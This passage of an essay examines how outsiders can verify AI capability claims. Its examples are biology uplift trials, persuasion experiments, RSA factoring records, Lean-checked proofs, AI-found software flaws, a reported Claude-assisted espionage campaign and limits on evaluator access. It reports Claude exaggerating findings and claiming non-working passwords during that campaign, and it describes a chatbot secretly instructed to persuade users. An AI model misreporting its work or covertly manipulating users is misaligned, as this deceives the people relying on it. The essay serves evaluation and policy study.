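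In May 2025 Anthropic reported a much larger difference in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, but every participant still made critical errors. In the card, Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not state that it assigned people to groups at random.

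Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by no more than 2.8. Opus 4's multiple was lower, but the company judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. The card gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, without explaining what the 13 points measure. Even if they are only the typical spread between individuals, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the multiple runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 and so supports the company's caution.

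A second threshold, for significant additional risk, was five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so no model could have reached the threshold, which would have been 125%. Anthropic's alternative was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

Planning trials do not test laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did, run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without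 guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. The AI might therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

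The range is wide because very few people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The team had planned for much higher success rates, and specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately were also too optimistic.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
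|---|---|---|
| Rate the team assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate the forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real difference, depends on these rates as well as on the number of people. If the planning figures had been right, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate the team saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

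The result is therefore good evidence against help that would let most novices finish the work, but weak evidence against help that would double a small success rate. Such a doubling might matter a good deal in biology if many people tried. The Argonne physicists could test the hafnium claim far more decisively, because it implied a change thousands of times larger than the smallest they could detect.

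Other outcomes tended to favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference is significant, but excluding everyone else weakens the protection of random assignment. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, but these results overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones. In an analysis devised after the trial, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most plausible reading is that AI helped modestly, but it may not have helped at all.

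### Why high scores gave novices little help

The team had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models beat experts on some of these. Specialists write the questions in such tests, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter and may not recognise a wrong answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

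Many readers took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For one of the tasks, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The models had also often given them bad advice. Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked.

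On that count, 12 of the 29 people who made the right choices succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was 41% rather than 21%. The other 17 failed, so practical skill was an obstacle too. Some of those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the practical work even if they had chosen correctly, as Rodriguez and colleagues accept.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If poor manual skill was the main problem, a better chatbot would change little, but if bad advice was the main problem, novices with newer models should do better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect more uplift, but the study tested only the models, and it would take another trial to show how much better novices do with them.

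Their analysis also bears on how researchers should design trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that such studies should aim for a rich description of how people use AI rather than statistical power. Without the conversations and notebooks, nobody could have distinguished bad advice from poor technique. But description alone can't establish that people did better with AI than they would have without it, and a developer that sets its threshold as a multiple needs a reasonably precise estimate.

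### Persuasion in a conversation and in daily use

Researchers can run much larger trials of persuasion, because a participant needs only a screen and a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

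AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8, even though they chose the issues and were paid to prepare. Professional canvassers managed about 7. In the final experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

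The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of text it produced. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

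In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, had people use it for a month, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

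| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |

The result from the open conversation supports Hackenburg and colleagues. A five-point scale runs from 1 to 5, so a change of 0.49 is about 12% of its length, close to the 13 points out of 100 in the British experiments. A separate team thus found an effect of about the same size in another country and on another issue. The study did not test whether AI beats skilled humans, since it used no human persuaders.

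The covert arm instead tests how far a company could shift opinion by secretly instructing its chatbot. One obstacle is that people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the policy mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's chatbot. By the end, 40% of the group had still not seen it mentioned.

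Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the group's average opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who met the argument because of the experiment, only a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. Timing probably widened the gap too. People in the open conversation gave their opinion straight afterwards, whereas those in the covert group might have met the argument weeks earlier, and the British follow-up shows how much such effects can fade.

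The covert result does not show that secret persuasion is harmless. The range for the effect on a vote reaches 3.7 points, enough to decide a close election, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But pushing harder risks putting users off. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

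Which experiment matters more depends on the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested roughly the situation of a fraudster or fundraiser who can keep someone talking, while Velez and colleagues provide better evidence about quiet manipulation of a chatbot's ordinary users.

### How trial results age

A null result about AI applies only to the models tested, which developers may replace before the trial is over, whereas the Argonne team's null result from 2001 still holds because hafnium nuclei have not changed. In Active Site's eight-week trial, participants got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last one. The AI group's result therefore averages over several models, mostly the older ones, and can't show how novices would have done with GPT-5 from the start. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. According to METR (2026), a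 team of four took more than a year to set up and run the trial, although the next one should be quicker.

Positive results tend to stay valid longer than negative ones. If novices do much better with one model, they will probably do at least as well with a more capable successor, unless its developer has added safeguards. When a trial finds that a model gives little or no help, the next model may still help.

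Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed more than 11,000 research records. The median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that this delay comes largely from researchers' choice of model, rather than from the slowness of research. About 62% of the randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other research, though there were only 22 such trials. The researchers suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the old one.

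That would help in biology too, provided the researchers record which model each person used and when. Otherwise, changing the model partway through a trial makes the result harder to interpret. Half of the randomised medical trials that named a model did not identify it precisely enough to show which version participants used.

Developers can test a new model by itself much faster than they can run a trial. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new biology tests of this kind that OpenAI published in November 2026, including predicting the results of unpublished experiments and running a simulated laboratory. Such tests also become outdated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing benchmark tasks no longer help to distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains were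 concentrated in difficult tasks which, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. The laboratory trial is worth repeating with current models because the novices in 2025 worked with models that lacked those gains.

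## Results that can be checked directly, and reports of real misuse

A trial with people takes months and usually leaves a range of plausible answers. Anyone can settle some other claims about AI in seconds, without repeating the work, because the model helped produce something easy to test, such as the factors of a large number. But the test applies only to the product, while a claim of dangerous capability is usually about the system that made it.

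### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. The largest anyone had factored by 2020 had 829 binary digits, or bits, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*.

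On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 862 bits, as Cook (2026) notes in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the help of the company's model Claude.

Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the number and its two factors, so a reader can begin the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Multiplying those gives 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. A computer can check all 270 digits instantly, and a match could not result from a faulty detector, a lenient grader or a lucky sample.

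Publishing a number's factors also lets a group prove a dangerous ability without revealing its method. Banks and websites typically use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. A group that could break them could show this by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, an unsolved number on the same list. Supporters of the secret hafnium test, TRIP, had no comparable way to convince outsiders. The absence of published factors is weaker evidence about whether anyone can break these keys, since a group might prefer to keep its success quiet.

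Most results in cryptography are harder to check. In November 2026 rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. The paper it published on 30 November instead described theoretical attacks on newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, as Ferreira (2026) explains in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that cryptographers considered the result real, but that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT saw no threat to today's encryption. A theoretical attack produces no factors that outsiders can multiply to check it, so they needed experts to interpret the result. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, describes CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers whose purpose is to separate real breaks from false alarms.

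### What the factors leave open

The factors of RSA-260 were obviously correct, but people could not tell how Lu had found them. He said he used only "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI and that, according to a colleague, the work might have taken seven months or more.

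Six days after the announcement, Lu published a very different account, in which Cognition's AI agent, Devin, helped write and tune the code and organise the computation, and the main run took about two weeks. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by the Root.cz contributor kjfriedo, summarises the details. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's run took ten days.

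| | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| AI system | Devin | Claude |
| Computing used | About 13 GPU-years | About 30 GPU-years |
| Length of the run | About two weeks | Ten days |
| Method | Known algorithm, adapted for GPUs | Known algorithm, adapted for GPUs |

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a GPU-year is the work one such chip does in a year. Lu put the cost of his run at about $414,000. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that Weis used spare capacity on as many as 2,048 GPUs.

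Outsiders can't check these costs by multiplying the factors, but they can check whether they are plausible. Both runs used the number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size. Its running time for a number N grows roughly in line with:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The reported figures give a ratio of about 2.2, which is close given that the two companies may have used different chips and software. This is consistent with the statement that neither record depended on a new algorithm.

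The formula implies that a 1,024-bit key, a size some old systems still use, should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That is roughly 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs running continuously. A 2,048-bit key should take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. The records are therefore a good reason to retire 1,024-bit keys, but they are very little evidence about the safety of 2,048-bit ones.

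These results show that agents can help an expert adapt difficult software to new hardware. They do not show how much of the work the expert did, or whether a less skilled person could have managed it with the same agent. Only a comparison with people working without the agent could establish that. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a case in which the human contribution is at least acknowledged, with agents and cryptographers working together to find cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys.

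### Machine-checked proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether any setting of the switches meets all of them. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Under the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs grows exponentially with n, at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is a fixed number above zero.

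Both companies' papers give an algorithm that runs in about 2^(n × r) time, where r is proportional to log log n / √(log n). As n grows, r shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms that the steps lead to the theorem as typed into the file, but it can't confirm that this theorem means what the paper claims. A person who trusts Lean can therefore skip the proof but still has to read the statement, which is much less work. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) used the same underlying method to prove a related theorem. The theorem's statement is 13 lines long and its proof about 35,000. Anthropic's Lean proof is about 152,000 lines long.

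The statement of a Lean theorem matters because it can differ from the announced result. OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slower algorithm than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. But r still shrinks to zero, so the theorem still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the statement correctly expresses the intended result with the slower running time.

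Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, and other copies of the models that wrote the proof reviewed it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) criticises this arrangement. The criticism of the comparison is fair, because copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way. It doesn't apply to the steps of the proof, which Lean checks by the same rules whoever wrote them.

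Volunteers soon did some of the missing work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements. Carlos Toledo found that the Lean proofs counted steps on an idealised computer, while the papers gave times for a more ordinary one. Within two weeks he reported machine checks that connected the two. Rousseau re-proved the part of the method he needed without importing anything from either company's files. They could do this because the companies had published their proofs in full.

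The theorem is now much better established than the account of how the models found it. Anthropic says its model discovered the algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input" (a token is a short piece of text). OpenAI's model found one on the same day. A team at OpenAI then spent ten days rewriting the first version, which Science called "completely unreadable", according to Novaknown. The theorem is proven, but a Lean file does not record who had the ideas, so Anthropic's statement about human input is still only one lab's report.

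The second company's success is useful evidence about AI, because it suggests that the ability was not limited to one developer's model. It adds little confidence in the theorem, since Lean had already checked one proof.

The discovery is also a real result with no direct practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a puzzle. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports a similar limit for Anthropic's algorithm. If the discovery is worrying, it is because a model able to make it might make others that do have a use.

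### Failed attempts

To judge how likely that is, an evaluator would want to know how often such models fail. Suppose a developer has a model try 200 famous problems, and it has a 1% chance of solving each. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it does, the developer can announce a correct solution to a famous problem, and that solution will look the same as one from a model that solves most problems it tries.

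A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous. When answers are easy to check, a user can throw away the wrong ones and keep the right one, and pays only for the computing. But someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs a list of everything it tried. Anthropic's figure of 14 million tokens is the amount used to reach a success, and it leaves out attempts on problems the model failed to solve.

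### Confirmed software flaws

Developers also report that their models have found previously unknown flaws in real software. The software's maintainers can check such a report by reproducing the flaw, and then publish a patch to correct it. Their confirmation is good evidence that the flaw exists, because they gain little by accepting a false report, which would waste their time and might embarrass them.

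A patch is weaker evidence of severity. Maintainers also patch faults that an attacker could hardly use, either because few people run that part of the program or because another defence blocks the attack. Some patches are precautions. A developer's count of "vulnerabilities" may therefore mix serious dangers with ordinary bugs, and the maintainer's own rating is more informative than the existence of a patch. Counts can also be misleading when several reports have the same cause, as in Anthropic's Firefox test.

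A patch reveals even less about how the model found the flaw. Staff may have pointed the model to the right part of the program, or filtered out a hundred false reports before sending a good one. Another researcher may have found the same flaw already. Even if the model worked alone, its predecessor might have done as well with the same budget, a doubt Epoch AI raised about Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could test this by running both models on the same version of the same program, with equal budgets, and having maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

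Few of the flaws credited to Mythos Preview had been fixed when Anthropic announced the model, so outsiders could use public patches to check only a tiny part of the total. The small share is less of a problem than how the sample was selected. If an independent expert picks ten reports at random from a thousand and all ten are real, one can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the thousand are real. Ten patched flaws do not support the same conclusion, because maintainers may have fixed the clearest or most urgent ones first.

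### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

Besides confirmed flaws, which show what someone might do with a model, there are reports of what people have done. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, reported that a group had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

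Security researchers objected that the report contained almost nothing they could check. Companies that describe an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own records and find out whether they were attacked too. Anthropic's report included none, and it did not name the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made this criticism and added that the report described ordinary techniques that existing defences could detect. Others doubted that attackers could get a model to do so much work independently when legitimate users often could not, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

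Anthropic had some good reasons for withholding details. Victims may not want publicity, and the company said it had notified affected organisations and was working with the authorities. But it could have given indicators to other security companies in confidence and asked one of them to say publicly whether the indicators supported its account.

The missing evidence affects some of Anthropic's conclusions more than others. Anthropic could see what users asked Claude to do and what Claude did, so it was unusually well placed to report that the misuse took place, but less well placed to say who the users were. The figure of 80% to 90% is the hardest to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. A model that scans thousands of computers performs many steps, but the attackers had chosen the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic also could not see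 any work the attackers did elsewhere.

Anthropic first announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no way to find the right figure themselves. But Anthropic also volunteered that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, which made the story less dramatic.

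### Official warnings in late 2026

A year later government agencies were describing AI-assisted attacks as a general trend. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency thought the attacks were quicker, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and that sound security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

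On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The two agencies roughly agree on the timing. The FBI's warning is alarming because of who is under attack, while the British statement deals more with how the attacks work and is less alarming about what defenders can do. Both can be right, since an old technique can do great harm to a power station or hospital that has neglected its defences.

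Government agencies have an advantage over a single developer, because they hear from many victims and their information is not limited to one company's model. But similar warnings from two agencies may not be independent, because agencies share intelligence and may rely on the same security companies. Victims also have difficulty telling whether an attacker used AI, since a fast and persistent attack could come from ordinary automated software. Part of any rise in reported AI use may be due to investigators looking for it more often.

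The warnings make it easier to believe that attackers can get useful work out of AI models, which some critics had doubted. They do not confirm Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, because they provide no evidence about who attacked the 30 organisations or how much of the work Claude did.

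## What outsiders can check in AI, compared with hafnium

Carl Collins could dispute the Argonne team's null results but not prevent them, because the team had its own samples and X-ray source. An outsider who doubts a developer's report about an AI model usually has to ask that developer for the model, so how much the outsider can check depends on what the developer agrees to provide.

### What an outside tester needs

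A tester needs the version of the model that the claim describes. Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may receive a version quite different from the one the public gets. If testers wait for the public version, its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on how fast customers can send queries may leave testers with too few results for a reliable conclusion.

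To find out what the model itself can do, the tester needs a version the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the filters that screen questions and answers. With these safeguards on, it is hard to tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, though its written reasoning helps if the tester can see it. A tester who wants to know how dangerous the released product is should instead leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.

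Without the developer's own instructions and software tools, a tester may also fail to repeat a result simply because of a worse set-up.

Expert staff then need time to build tests, run them and fix what goes wrong. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often find only obvious weaknesses.

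Charnock and colleagues sort these conditions into three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries and answers, written reasoning, a version without refusals, control of the filters | The standing instructions given to the model, its tools, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
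| 2 | Extra training on the tester's own data, the probability the model gives to each possible word | How the developer ran its tests, and with what settings | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | A full view of the model's internal workings | Details of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The word probabilities in level 2 save time because a tester can read off how likely the model is to give a certain answer instead of asking the same question hundreds of times to estimate it. Extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Level 3 should give the most accurate results, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying it on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the underlying files private.

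Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with deep access could work out trade secrets, and one with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that secure connections, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries can address most of these risks, and that developers could already provide level 2 access.

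### Independence and the AEF-1 standard

A tester with full technical access is still not independent if the developer can edit the report. The AI Evaluator Forum addressed this in 2025 with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and "analytic autonomy", meaning that they decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

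AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can both accept the standard but disagree about what it requires.

Adan and colleagues raise a different problem, that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They ask who can get access and keep it when the next model comes out. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access were never more than partly independent. A developer that gives an evaluator free use of its models can also withdraw it, which may discourage the evaluator from publishing awkward findings.

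They also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. A report may therefore list many institutes when only a few ran the tests, so the number that collected data is a better measure of how many groups have confirmed a result.

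### Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, using its own tests rather than repeating Anthropic's. In one set, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier.

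AISI's harder test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, but one success was enough to show that the model could complete the attack.

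The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding much from this failure, because the model got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems. Its performance was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI was right to be cautious. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower matter more, because any reassurance drawn from the April failure was out of date about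 a month later. They don't show whether the earlier version lacked the ability or only needed more attempts or a larger budget.

Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, also assessed Mythos Preview. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that CETaS director Sacha Babuta told a conference the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems by itself, though he was optimistic about the outlook. His informed opinion fits AISI's results, but it adds less evidence than another set of measurements would.

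The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between outsiders who confirm a developer's own evaluation and outsiders who apply independent methods. AISI applied independent methods, so a mistake in Anthropic's tests would not have affected AISI's results. Those results are therefore good support for Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview was a big step forward in hacking, but they provide little evidence about Anthropic's particular figures.

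Several of Anthropic's claims remained out of reach:

- **Well-defended targets.** AISI's networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.
- **The number of flaws.** The law firm Linklaters repeats reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders can examine the few that Anthropic has described, such as a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. AISI's tests on simulated networks cannot confirm a total for real software.
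- **The severity of the flaws.** Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that the model reportedly helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, but that nobody had disclosed how severe they were. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, of which 14 were of high severity. If only one in 20 of the 271 was as serious, the two models would be level on the flaws that matter most.
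- **The risk report.** Anthropic had redacted important sections. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that bear on safety, even though they regard this as the most cooperative disclosure by any developer.

### What developers promise outside evaluators

Anthropic voluntarily let AISI test Mythos Preview. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI first published in December 2025 and later revised, scores the commitments in 12 developers' published safety policies.

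| Commitment | Highest scores | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Let third parties replicate capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Lower |
| Let third parties replicate tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 10% or less |
| Let outside evaluators report independently, without suppression | None | All 12 scored 0% |

Even the better scores for replicating capability tests were given for promises that leave the decision to the company. The scores measure written commitments rather than behaviour, and a developer can be more open than its policy requires. Anthropic also replaced its policy while SaferAI was completing the study. But an evaluator who has found something embarrassing needs a promise, made in advance, that they can publish it, and the policies studied contained no such promise.

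Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff for information. Charnock and colleagues recount that when METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this without seeing those results.

In October 2026 a dispute broke out over how OpenAI's staff had communicated with METR. OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how staff communicated with METR, although talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged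 open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. An outsider would have to see the policy and the messages to judge whether that happened. Whoever is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less if they are unsure what the rules allow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests agreeing before a review begins which systems, information and staff the evaluators can access. That would help with this problem, and both sides could point to a document if they later disagreed.

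Some governments are starting to require outside checks by law instead of relying on developers' goodwill. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor could do this without repeating any capability test. Draft EU rules would give regulators wider access, letting them examine a model's underlying files, the computers that run it and anything else the developer's own employees can see, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). In the United States, the White House has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, but an expert interviewed by PoliticsHome said governments were still "basically expecting the AI developer to police its own products".

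### The two cases compared

| | Hafnium isomer | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Very scarce, but national laboratories made their own | Easy to copy, but developers keep closed models to themselves |
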